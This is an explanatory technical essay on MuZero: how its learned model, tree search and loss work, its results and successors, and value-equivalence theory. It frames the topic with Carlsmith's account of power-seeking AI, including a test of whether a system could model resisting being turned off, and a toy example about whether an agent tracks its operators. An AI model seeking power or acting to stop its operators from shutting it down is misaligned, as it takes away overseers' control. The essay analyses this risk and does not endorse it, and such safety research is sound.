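# What MuZero-style agents model, and what they leave out about themselves and the world

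## Planning with a model, and the question of strategic awareness

MuZero is a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2019. It plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Go and Atari video games. Before each move, it plans by comparing the likely outcomes of many possible sequences of moves. Earlier programs of this kind needed the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero instead learns a model from the games it plays and uses it in place of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained the model to predict only the score that a move brings, the score still to come, and the moves that the planning will favour. The model can differ from the real game in all other respects.

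Writers on AI safety are interested in programs like MuZero because some of the risks they discuss arise only in a system that both plans and understands its own position in the world. MuZero clearly plans, but it is much less clear how much it understands about its position, or how much a larger agent of the same design could understand.

### Rewards, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the consequences of their actions. At each step, the agent takes an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) applies these terms to board games, where the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward is the result, commonly +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Moves before the end of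 the game earn 0.

The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, adds the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so an agent can reason about the future without remembering the past. Real games do not always fit this assumption perfectly. Chess, for example, has rules about repetition, and the current board does not show whether the same position has occurred before. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 board positions as its input in chess so that it could predict draws correctly.

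A policy is a rule for acting. In general, it assigns a probability, written π(a|s), to each action a available in a state s. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. For example, a winning endgame has little value for a player who cannot win from it.

Future rewards usually count for less the further away they are. If r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, then the return from step t is

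G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … = r_t + γ G_{t+1}

and the value of a state is the expected return from it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked case. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it lies 15 steps away and for 0.84 if it lies 17 steps away, so the quicker route is slightly better. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. MuZero uses γ = 1 in board games, where a slow win is as good as a fast one, and 0.997 in Atari.

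The survey also describes 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. Under this interpretation, a discount of 0.997 corresponds to an expected run of about 330 steps. The people who set the discount can interpret it this way, but an agent can learn under it without any concept of an ending.

### Habit, planning and search

An agent that has learned how much reward each action tends to bring can act by looking up the best one. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* links this lookup to the psychology of habit. The stored value summarises past experience and contains no account of why the action worked. Lookup takes little computation, but the stored values change only after the agent has experienced the new consequences for itself. Planning instead uses a causal model, which predicts the state and reward that would follow an action. This takes more computation, but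 the agent can respond as soon as the model changes.

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by changing the value of a reward. An established habit persists after its reward has lost its value, as *Motivational control of habits* explains, whereas goal-directed behaviour adjusts. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, think it likely that the two are ends of a spectrum.

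In reinforcement learning the corresponding terms are *model-free* and *model-based*. A model-based agent can get its model from the known rules of a problem or learn one. When MuZero was published, model-free agents led in Atari, where the images are complex and learned models had performed poorly, while planners led in chess and Go, where precise lookahead matters and the rules supply a perfect model.

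A planner of this kind typically searches a tree. The root is the present position, the branches are possible moves, and the leaves are the positions where the lookahead stops. A late position in noughts and crosses is enough to show the procedure. Three squares are empty, and X is to move:

```
X O X
O . O
. X .
```

Each of the three available moves gives X two ways to complete a line on the next turn, so that count doesn't distinguish them, but lookahead does. If X takes a corner, O wins by taking the centre and completing the middle row. If X takes the centre, O has no winning reply and can block only one corner, so X wins in the other.

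We can give each position a value by working backwards from the leaves, as Plaat does with a larger tree for the same game. A finished game has the value of its result. A position where X is to move has the highest value among its successors, and a position where O is to move has the lowest, because O picks whatever is worst for X. The centre therefore gets +1 and each corner gets −1.

The full game tree in chess or Go is far too large to search, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds only part of it. The program runs many simulations, each following a path from the root to a position not yet in the tree. It favours moves that have a high average value so far, moves it has seldom tried, and moves to which a neural network assigns a high probability in advance, called the *policy prior*. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the program includes this estimate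 in the average for every move on the path.

In the small example, the first simulation through a corner might pair it with a weak reply by O and return +1. Later simulations reach O's reply in the centre and return −1. After one win and nine losses, the corner's average is −0.8 while the centre's is still +1, so a growing share of the simulations goes through the centre. When the search ends, the program chooses its real move according to how often it has visited each option. The policy prior is roughly like a habit, a quick guess from past experience that the search can overrule.

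*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, which uses this kind of search. AlphaZero was given the rules, started from random play and learned by playing against itself. It lost none of its 100 chess games against the champion program Stockfish, although it examined about 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. A learned model replaces the rules inside MuZero's search tree, though MuZero is still given the legal moves for the real position at the root. The model represents situations as *latent states*, which are vectors of numbers, and computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. With this model,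 MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games. A *MuZero-style agent* is any agent that learns a latent model from reward, value and policy targets and chooses its actions by searching in that model.

### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the worry that advanced AI systems could seek power over people in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith argues that power helps with many objectives, so a capable planner might pursue it as a means even if its final objective has nothing to do with power. This reasoning applies only to a system that plans and whose models cover matters such as power. Carlsmith defines a term for each condition.

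A system engages in **agentic planning** if it uses models of the world to make plans for achieving its objectives and then carries out those plans. It also has **strategic awareness** if those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Carlsmith's standard case of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The planner has a model that connects actions with outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. For Carlsmith, a system counts as planning, whatever algorithm it uses, if it comes close enough to this pattern to justify the same predictions about its behaviour. Pulling a hand from a hot stove looks more like a reflex than a plan, and thermostats and forest fires do not qualify.

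The definition also does not require objectives to be long-term or stay the same across circumstances, the system to keep learning after training, or plans to concern the external environment. Carlsmith therefore counts MuZero, AlphaZero and the earlier DeepMind program AlphaGo as agentic planners. This is hard to dispute, since MuZero's search literally carries out the two elements. Carlsmith is less sure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Its strategies are long and flexible, but it is unclear how far it represents the long-term consequences of its actions.

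Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system could use its models to answer questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because "its models are limited to the Go board".

A system can plan well with very little knowledge of the world, partly because good planning requires accuracy only about whatever connects the available actions with the reward. In a board game, that is a very small part of the world. The noughts and crosses tree above contains squares, marks and results, but not the person who drew the grid, and adding that person would not change any of the values. A perfect player of the game could therefore fully satisfy the definition of agentic planning and have no strategic awareness.

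The verdict on AlphaGo does not automatically apply to MuZero, and Carlsmith does not judge whether MuZero has strategic awareness. AlphaGo looked ahead using rules that programmers had written, so anyone can find out what those rules cover by reading them. MuZero learned its model in training, and the model's latent states may contain whatever helps the predictions. Finding out what they contain requires studying the inputs, the training and the trained network.

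### Being affected, carrying information, and using it

The word "know" is confusing here because it conflates three relations a system can have to a fact. The fact may affect the system, the system may carry information about the fact, and the system may use that information when it plans.

*Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the state of the world, the observation the agent receives, and the internal state the agent computes from its observations. An observation can omit much of the world's state. In a maze, the same view of a door may fit many locations, and an agent with only that view cannot tell them apart. For a chess program, the world includes the computer, its power supply and the *operators* (the people who train, run, interrupt and shut down the agent), but the observation consists of board positions.

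The number of simulations that operators allow for each move affects how MuZero plays, but it is not an input to the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with 800 simulations per move, about 0.1 seconds of search, and its play improved when they tested it with up to 10 seconds. Given the same history of positions and the same weights, the network computes the same latent state whether 50 or 5,000 simulations follow.

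A system *carries information* about a fact if its internal state varies with the fact in a way that an observer could in principle read off. MuZero may carry a little information about its search budget. Its input includes earlier positions from the same game, and longer searches lead to stronger moves, so the recent history may reflect how long the program has been searching. A researcher could test for this with a *probe*, a small predictor trained to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activations. The probe might do better than chance, or it might find nothing, since the training does not require the latent state to preserve this information.

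*Using* the information would take more. A human player who is short of time steers towards simple positions because she expects to make mistakes in complicated ones. For MuZero to do the same as part of a plan, its estimates for imagined moves would have to depend on a representation of the budget. Altering that representation while leaving the board unchanged would then have to change its choice of move.

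Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires a system to use its models of the world in generating plans. A text predictor like OpenAI's GPT-3 might well have sophisticated models of the world, Carlsmith notes, but it would not qualify unless it used them this way. A successful probe therefore cannot establish strategic awareness by itself. Behaviour is even weaker evidence. For example, MuZero learns its board-game values from the results of games it played under a fixed search budget. If it tends to go wrong in complicated positions under that budget, those positions will acquire low values, and the trained program will tend to avoid them. This would look like the caution of a player who is short of time, but it could happen without any representation of the budget.

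## How MuZero learns its model and plans with it

MuZero chooses each move by searching in its learned model, and it trains the model on the games these searches produce. The search uses the network's predictions, and the network learns to predict the results of the search. Only this loop and the network's design shape the latent state, so a single decision and a single training update are enough to show how information gets into it.

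### Three functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the model into three functions, all of them neural networks:

s⁰ = h(o_1, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The representation function h turns the observations so far, o_1 to o_t, into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy p, which gives a probability for every action, and a value v. The superscript k in sᵏ counts simulated steps since the last real observation, so s³ is the latent state after three simulated steps.

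Suppose the program is playing Go and its search tests a corner move followed by a particular reply. The program computes s⁰ from the recent boards, s¹ from s⁰ and the corner move, and s² from s¹ and the reply. The prediction function then gives a value for s². The program never produces a picture of the board with the two new stones on it.

The representation function runs only once per decision, at the root of the tree, where it produces the latent state s⁰. If s⁰ does not encode some feature of the current situation, that feature cannot affect any prediction deeper in the tree. The dynamics function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state, which suits chess and Go but not a game with dice.

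### Searching with the model

Each simulation in the tree search adds one node and updates the statistics along its path. For each action a at a node with latent state s, the program stores the number of visits N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) and the policy prior P(s,a). On the way down it always takes the action with the highest score, where the score is

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · [√(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))] · [c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s,b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

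The sums run over all actions b at the node, and the constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. The term added to Q(s,a) is a bonus proportional to the action's prior, and it shrinks as that action's visit count grows.

For example, suppose a node has had 100 visits. Move A has 60 of them, with an average value of 0.60 and a prior of 0.5. Move B has 9, with an average value of 0.55 and a prior of 0.2. The last bracket comes to about 1.255, so A scores 0.60 + 0.5 × (10/61) × 1.255 = 0.70, and B scores 0.55 + 0.2 × (10/10) × 1.255 = 0.80. The next simulation goes through B, although B has a lower average value and a lower prior.

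The logarithm has very little effect at MuZero's search sizes. After 800 visits, it has raised the last bracket only from 1.25 to 1.29, so *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020) gives a simplified rule that leaves it out.

When a simulation reaches an action the search has not yet tried at the current node, the program calls g once to get the reward and the new latent state, then f once to get the policy and value there. The policy supplies the priors for the new node's actions. MuZero uses the network's value estimate alone, whereas older programs of this type estimated the value of a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game.

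The program then works back up the path. For each action, it sums the discounted rewards predicted from there to the new node, adds the new node's discounted value, and includes the total in the action's average. If the simulation through B returns 0.35, B's average drops to (9 × 0.55 + 0.35)/10 = 0.53.

Two adjustments make this work across games. Atari scores range from tens to millions, and values that large would outweigh the prior, so the program rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. In two-player games, a position that is good for one side is bad for the other, so DeepMind's published pseudocode (the GitHub user ipsec hosts a copy as *MuZero pseudocode*) tracks whose turn it is at each node and reverses the sign of the value accordingly. Programmers thus supplied the alternation of turns, and the model did not have to learn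 it.

After the last simulation, the program selects a real action from the visit counts at the root:

π(a) = N(a)^{1/T} / Σ_b N(b)^{1/T}

The temperature T controls how random the choice of move is. If three moves have 60, 30 and 10 visits, then T = 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while T = 0.5 gives 78%, 20% and 2%. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 during training. For board games, the pseudocode sets T to 1 for the first 30 moves and then picks the most visited move. Visit counts are a safer guide than average values, because a move can have a high average after one lucky evaluation but gets many visits only if its average stays high.

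When the environment returns a new observation, the program discards the search tree and starts again from a new s⁰. Errors in the model can build up within a search, but they do not carry over to the next real move.

### Where the training data come from

Like AlphaZero, MuZero starts from random play and learns from its own games. Some machines play games while others train the network. The playing machines use the latest copy of the network, which is updated every 1,000 training steps. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips for playing and 16 for training.

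Finished games go into a replay buffer, from which the trainers draw examples. The buffer holds the most recent million games for board games, and the most recent 125,000 sequences of 200 moves each for Atari. For every move, it stores the observation, the action, the reward, the visit counts from the search, and the search's estimate of the position's value.

The trainer starts each training example at a position drawn from the buffer. In board games, it draws every position with equal probability. In Atari, it more often draws positions where the search's value estimate differed most from the rewards that followed. The trainer computes s⁰ from the real observations at that position, then unrolls the model for K = 5 steps by applying g to the five actions the program took. At each step, it compares the predictions with the record. Training ran for a million batches, each with 2,048 examples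 in board games and 1,024 in Atari.

### The loss

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For an example that starts at time t, it is

l_t = Σ_{k=0..K} l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) + Σ_{k=0..K} l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + Σ_{k=1..K} l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + c‖θ‖²

This is the form in the 2020 journal version by Schrittwieser and colleagues. The 2019 preprint starts the reward sum at k = 0, where there is no predicted reward because g has not yet run. The last term penalises large network weights θ.

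The policy target π_{t+k} consists of the visit counts from the search at that point in the recorded game, as proportions. The reward target u_{t+k} is the reward that the environment gave. The value target z_{t+k} differs between the domains. In board games it is the final result of the game. In Atari, where games can last half an hour, it is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's own value estimate for the position ten steps ahead:

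z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ⁹u_{t+10} + γ¹⁰ν_{t+10}

Of MuZero's training targets, only the rewards and the board-game results come straight from the environment. The policy targets, and part of the Atari value targets, come from searches that used an earlier copy of the same network. A reader of *MuZero Intuition* asked how this could teach the network anything. Schrittwieser answered that a search combines many value estimates to produce a better policy than the network's first output, and the network can then train towards that policy.

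The policy loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ π log p, which is smallest when p equals π. For board games, MuZero uses squared error for the value and leaves out the reward term, since the only reward is the result. For Atari, it uses cross-entropy for both the value and the reward, after converting each number into a distribution over 601 categories. Schrittwieser explains that this keeps the size of the updates independent of the scores, which run to 21 in Pong and over a million in Atlantis.

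A small invented game shows the calculation. The player stands two squares to the left of a coin worth 1 and can move left or right. In the recorded game it moved right twice and took the coin, and it gained nothing afterwards. There is no discounting. The trainer unrolls the model for two steps, with squared error for reward and value, and obtains the following:

| Step k | Reward: predicted, target | Value: predicted, target | Probability of "right": predicted, target | Loss at this step |
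|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8, 1 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.04 + 0.526 = 0.566 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.551 = 0.651 |
| 2 | 0.8, 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.693 = 0.743 |

The value target falls from 1 to 0 at step 2 because the agent has already collected the coin and no reward remains. The policy loss at step 0 is −(0.8 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.3) = 0.526, and the other policy losses are computed the same way. The total loss is 1.96, excluding the weight penalty.

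Only 0.44 of this total reflects error. Perfect predictions would still give a total of 1.52, because cross-entropy is never below the uncertainty in the target itself. At step 2, for example, the predicted policy is exactly right and still adds 0.693. The pseudocode also divides the effect that errors at steps 1 to K have on the weights by K, so in this example each later step has half the influence of step 0.

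### What the loss leaves out

The table for the coin game has no column for the screen's appearance. If the background had changed from blue to green after the first move, every number in the table could have stayed the same. The replay buffer contains the next five observations, but the model doesn't receive them as inputs during the unroll and doesn't have to predict them.

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the latent state s¹ with the player's real position, or with the latent state that h would compute from the next real observation. MuZero can therefore represent the same position differently when it looks ahead to it and when it reaches it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Models built on this principle are called value-equivalent, and they need to match the environment only in their values.

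The loss also doesn't require the model to follow the rules of the game. If the latent state after an imagined chess move matched no possible position, the loss would not increase as long as the predictions were right.

All three do influence training indirectly. The real game determined which rewards arrived and which moves were possible. The policy target for step 1 came from a search that began with the real observation at that step. To predict that target well, the model has to retain whatever affected the search. So information about the world reaches the model to the extent that it changed a reward, a result or a visit count.

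### Inputs and actions

The inputs set an outer limit on what the latent state can contain. Schrittwieser and colleagues list them in an appendix, and the pseudocode gives the number of actions:

| | Go | Chess | Shogi | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | last 8 boards | last 100 boards | last 8 boards | last 32 colour frames of 96 × 96 pixels, and last 32 actions |
| Actions | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 | 18 |
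| Size of latent state | 19 × 19 × 256 | 8 × 8 × 256 | 9 × 9 × 256 | 6 × 6 × 256 |

The 362 actions in Go are placing a stone on one of the board's 361 points, or passing. A chess action specifies the square a piece moves from, the square it moves to, and the piece a pawn becomes if it promotes. An Atari action is a joystick position combined with the button being pressed or not.

Atari is the only domain in which the input includes the agent's own past actions. They are included because, unlike a move in chess, a button press in a video game may have no visible effect for a while, so the frames alone do not show what the agent did.

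MuZero's latent state in Atari is much smaller than the input, with 9,216 numbers compared to about 885,000 pixel values. In Go, the latent state has 92,416 numbers, while the eight input boards have only 2,888 points in total, so lack of space is unlikely to be the reason if a Go model leaves something out.

### Illegal moves and finished games

MuZero's search has access to the game only at the root, where the program removes illegal moves before the search begins. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat this as part of the standard problem, in which the environment supplies the available actions with each observation.

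Below the root, MuZero's search does not remove illegal moves. In chess, each node there has all 4,672 actions available, of which perhaps a few dozen would be legal in the corresponding position. The search rarely tries the illegal ones because the policy prior gives them very low probabilities. The prior learns this quickly because the search never visits illegal moves at the root, so they never appear in a policy target. If the search did try one, g would still return a latent state and f a value, but neither would correspond to anything in chess.

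The search also has no test for the end of a game, so it can go on to imagine moves after a checkmate. To keep this from distorting the averages, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat finished games in training as absorbing states, which no action can leave. The network should then predict the same value however far the search continues. The pseudocode from ipsec instead counts the result as a reward for the last move and sets the value target to 0 for every position after it, but the sum of reward and value is the same.

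So the model only has to predict that moves made after a game ends won't change the total reward, and it needs no separate representation of the game being over.

A game can also end for a reason outside its rules. The pseudocode stops chess games after 512 moves and Atari games after 27,000 decisions, or half an hour of play. The training program sets these limits, and the search does not check for them.

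### The original results

In the tests that Schrittwieser and colleagues reported, MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in the board games and 50 in Atari. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network.

The Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%. The previous best agent, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

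These averages hide large differences between games. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and in Skiing it did worse than random play. It probably failed in Montezuma's Revenge because a player needs a long series of correct moves to earn any points. An agent that never scores has reward and value targets of zero everywhere, and these targets don't train the model to represent the ladders, keys and doors that a person would notice at once.

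In Go, MuZero gained as much from searching longer with its learned model as another program gained with a perfect simulator, even when the searches were a hundred times longer than those in training. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report in *MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the journal paper, that increasing the time per move from 0.1 to 50 seconds raised MuZero's playing strength by more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale. They compare this to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional.

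Longer searches helped much less in Atari. Scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations, and the program already played well with the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) later measured model errors directly in smaller environments and in the Atari game Breakout.

Search still helped during Atari training. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that trained with more simulations per move learned faster and scored higher, although six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for good progress. When the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with a standard model-free one and removed the search, the same network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

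MuZero Reanalyze, a variant designed to get more out of each recorded game, returns to old games in the buffer and runs the search again with the latest network. The observations, actions and rewards stay the same, but the policy and value targets improve. With 200 million frames of play per game, a hundredth of what the main version used, it reached a median score of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier agent at that scale.

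### Descendants and applications

The journal paper left several extensions to later work, including games of chance and continuous actions, and researchers soon took these up. The *‘MuZero’ directory* on gwern.net lists a range of follow-up papers. Stochastic MuZero (2022) adds random events to the model, so that it can plan in backgammon and in the sliding-tile game 2048. Gumbel MuZero, another DeepMind project from 2022, changed how the search selects actions. According to its paper, it plays Go strongly with as few as two or four simulations per move.

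EfficientZero (2021) reduced the amount of play that MuZero needs for training. It added training losses, including one for the consistency of the latent states, and reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109% of human performance on a set of Atari games after two hours of play in each. The original MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to years of play.

DeepMind's first reported application of MuZero outside games was video compression, in work with YouTube published in February 2022. A program that compresses video has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame, since a frame that takes up more data leaves less for the others. DeepMind used a version of MuZero to make these decisions for VP9, a widely used video format, and it reduced the amount of data by an average of 4% at the same quality. The task affects real users, but the agent only picks one number for each frame,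 which is as narrow a decision as a move in a game.

MuZero is now standard teaching material. Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, covers it alongside other model-based methods and methods that learn from fixed sets of recorded data.

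## What the training objective allows the model to ignore

Many models can satisfy MuZero's loss equally well, because the loss covers only rewards, values and policies. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out which models are interchangeable for planning. We can use their theory to calculate how much of an environment a model can get wrong without making planning worse, and to identify which parts.

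### The Bellman operator and value equivalence

Planning with values repeats one calculation, called the Bellman operator. It starts from a function v that assigns a number to every state. For each state s, it replaces v(s) with the expected reward of the next action plus the discounted v of the state that follows:

T_π[v](s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) · v(s′) ]

Here p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. If the discount γ is below 1, applying the operator repeatedly makes any starting function v, even one that is 0 everywhere, converge to v_π, the true value function of the policy π.

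In this theory a model is a reward function r together with a transition function p, and each model has its own Bellman operator. Two models M and N are **value equivalent** with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π^M v = T_π^N v for every π in Π and every v in V.

For example, suppose that an action gives a reward of 2 and leads with equal probability to a state where v is 10 or a state where v is 0. With γ = 0.9, the update is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, where v is 5, also gives 6.5. The two models are equivalent for this function, although only the first is random. If V also includes a function that assigns 10, 8 and 5 to the three states, the updates for that function are 10.1 and 6.5, so the models are no longer equivalent.

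*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal. The best achievable value of a square is γ^d, where d is its distance from the goal. A model could therefore move the agent to the wrong square and still predict the right value, as long as that square is as far from the goal as the correct one. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a planner designed to use this freedom. Its predicted states only need to have the same value for the current goal as the real future states, and can otherwise differ from them.

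### Why the set of acceptable models shrinks

Each policy in Π and each function in V adds equations that an acceptable model must satisfy. Enlarging Π or V therefore either shrinks the set of acceptable models or leaves it unchanged. The true model satisfies all the equations, so it is never ruled out.

If the sets of policies and functions are large enough, only the true model passes every test. One test uses a function that is 1 in a single state s′ and 0 in all others, and a policy that always chooses action a. The Bellman update at state s is then r(s,a) plus γ times the probability of moving from s to s′. A model that has the right rewards and gets this update right must also have the right probability. Repeating the test for every state and action fixes the whole transition function. If the network is too limited to represent the true model, no model it can represent passes all the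 tests.

Many tests are redundant. A model that gives the correct expected values for two functions also does so for any weighted sum of them, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the expected values. Grimm and colleagues therefore count only linearly independent functions, meaning functions that are not weighted sums of the others. They treat policies similarly, except that the weights may differ from state to state.

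For a finite environment with known rewards, they bound the number of free dimensions left in the transition model:

free dimensions ≤ |S| (|S||A| − mk)

|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The number of independent policies is m, which is at most |A|, and the number of independent functions is k, which is at most |S|. A transition function has |S| × |S||A| entries, one for each combination of a state, an action and a next state. Each pairing of a policy with a function supplies one equation per state, so together they remove up to mk|S| dimensions. When m = |A| and k = |S|, nothing remains free.

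The bound is only an upper limit, because it doesn't account for the probabilities for each state and action having to sum to 1. With no policies or functions to satisfy, it gives |S|²|A| free dimensions, while the true number is |S||A|(|S| − 1).

### An operator bit

A small invented environment shows what these dimensions can contain. A task bit x is 1 when a machine is running, and a second bit w is 1 when an operator is present. The agent observes both bits and can either work or wait. With four states and two actions, the transition model has eight probability distributions over the four possible next states, each with three free numbers, which makes 24 free dimensions.

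Assume at first that neither the reward nor the changes in x depend on w. Suppose that the machine is off, the operator is present, and the agent works. In the real environment, the machine starts with probability 0.7, and the operator stays with probability 0.9. The model in the table predicts the machine correctly but predicts that the operator always leaves.

| Next state | Real probability | Model's probability | v when reward ignores w | v when reward depends on w |
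|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, operator present | 0.63 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Running, operator absent | 0.07 | 0.70 | 10 | 4 |
| Off, operator present | 0.27 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Off, operator absent | 0.03 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 |

With the first set of values, the expected value of the next state is 8.5 in both the environment and the model, despite the mistake about the operator.

"Always work" and "always wait" are two independent policies, so m = 2. Every function that depends only on x is a weighted sum of two functions, one for each value of x, so k = 2. The bound on such mistakes is therefore 4 × (4 × 2 − 2 × 2) = 16.

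All 16 free dimensions concern w. For each of the eight combinations of state and action, the equations fix the probability that the machine will be running. They leave open the probability that the operator will be present if the machine is running and the probability that the operator will be present if it is off, so each combination has two free numbers. There are 16 only if the next value of x is uncertain in every case. If x always changes predictably, one of the two possibilities never arises in each case, which leaves 8 dimensions, all still concerning w.

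Now suppose the machine earns less when no operator is present to collect its output. With the last column of values, the expected value of the next state is 7.99 in the environment and 3.40 in the model, so the same mistake about the operator produces a large error. Value functions can differ across all four states, so k can rise to 4. The bound then falls to 4 × (8 − 8) = 0, and the model has to predict the operator's arrivals and departures exactly.

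Making w relevant to the reward does not achieve this by itself. A single policy has one value function, and a model that has to be right only for that policy and that function must satisfy just one equation for each of the four states. This generally leaves 20 of the 24 dimensions free. They become fixed only when the agent has to evaluate enough different policies. Three value functions can be enough if no weighted sum of them is constant across the states, because the rule that probabilities sum to 1 supplies the fourth equation.

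### Proper value equivalence

The original definition is stricter than planning requires. If V contains every function, it includes one that is 1 when the operator is present and 0 otherwise. A model must then correctly predict whether the operator will be present, even if the operator has no effect on the reward.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require a model to be right only about value functions. They reach this definition by applying the Bellman operator k times instead of once and letting k grow. (This k is a number of steps, unrelated to the k in the bound.) In the limit, the starting function no longer matters, and the only condition left is that the model gives each policy its true value:

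v_π^M = v_π for every π in Π.

A model that satisfies this condition is **proper value equivalent**. Unlike the original class, the class of proper value equivalent models can contain many models even when Π includes every policy.

In the appendix to the paper, the states of the environment form a ring, and the agent moves from each state to the next, but a proper value equivalent model can leave the agent in the same state forever. Take a ring of two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5, where leaving A gives a reward of 3 and leaving B gives 0. The values are v(A) = 4 and v(B) = 2. Suppose the model instead keeps the agent wherever it starts, with a reward of 2 per step in A and 1 per step in B. The values are still 4 and 2. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* describes the general case, in which differences in immediate rewards and differences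 in futures cancel out in the total.

MuZero's Atari loss would penalise this model, because the loss also compares each predicted reward with the real one. It would not necessarily penalise errors in movement. In a grid of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues followed the best policy through a randomly chosen proper value equivalent model and found many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids. These errors had to cancel out, because the model still gave every policy its true value.

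The same paper proves a general result about variables like w. Suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. The proof uses a model in which y jumps to an arbitrary fixed value at the next step and stays there, while x behaves as it does in reality. Every such model is proper value equivalent, whichever value of y is chosen. In the machine example, one of these models would have an operator who is always present after the first step, and another would have an operator who is never present, but both would give the correct values.

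The set of policies Π that a model has to evaluate partly determines what the model may leave out. A policy of working only when the operator is present has a value that depends on w, even if the reward does not. If Π includes this policy, the model can no longer represent the operator arbitrarily.

These models are still good enough for planning. If a model gives every deterministic policy its true value, the best policy in the model is also a best policy in the environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that a weaker requirement would not be enough in general, because if it left out even one deterministic policy, that policy could be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

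### How closely MuZero's loss follows the theory

Grimm and colleagues connect the theory to MuZero by analysing a simplified version of its loss. They use squared errors for rewards and values, leave out the policy term, and treat the search's value estimate as equal to the network's own. They also assume that the examples come from the policy being evaluated, and that the largest error in the value function is at most a fixed multiple of its average error. They then prove that

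C · (expected MuZero loss) ≥ (proper value equivalence error)²

for some positive constant C. The error on the right measures how far v_π moves when the model's Bellman operator is applied K times, where K is the number of unrolled steps. It is 0 if the model gives π its true value. Reducing the loss therefore lowers a ceiling on this error.

The upper bound can be loose because even a perfect model has some prediction loss in an environment with random rewards, so the inequality does not rule out a real error in the model. The result also covers only the policy that generated the data, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires coverage of all deterministic policies.

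To narrow this gap, the researchers stored past policies with their value functions and trained the model to predict those values too. They tested this on the 57 Atari games with 500 million frames of play, using a version of MuZero without a replay buffer. The change improved the median score by a small but significant amount. They suggest that MuZero's usual replay buffer may have a similar effect because it contains games from many past policies.

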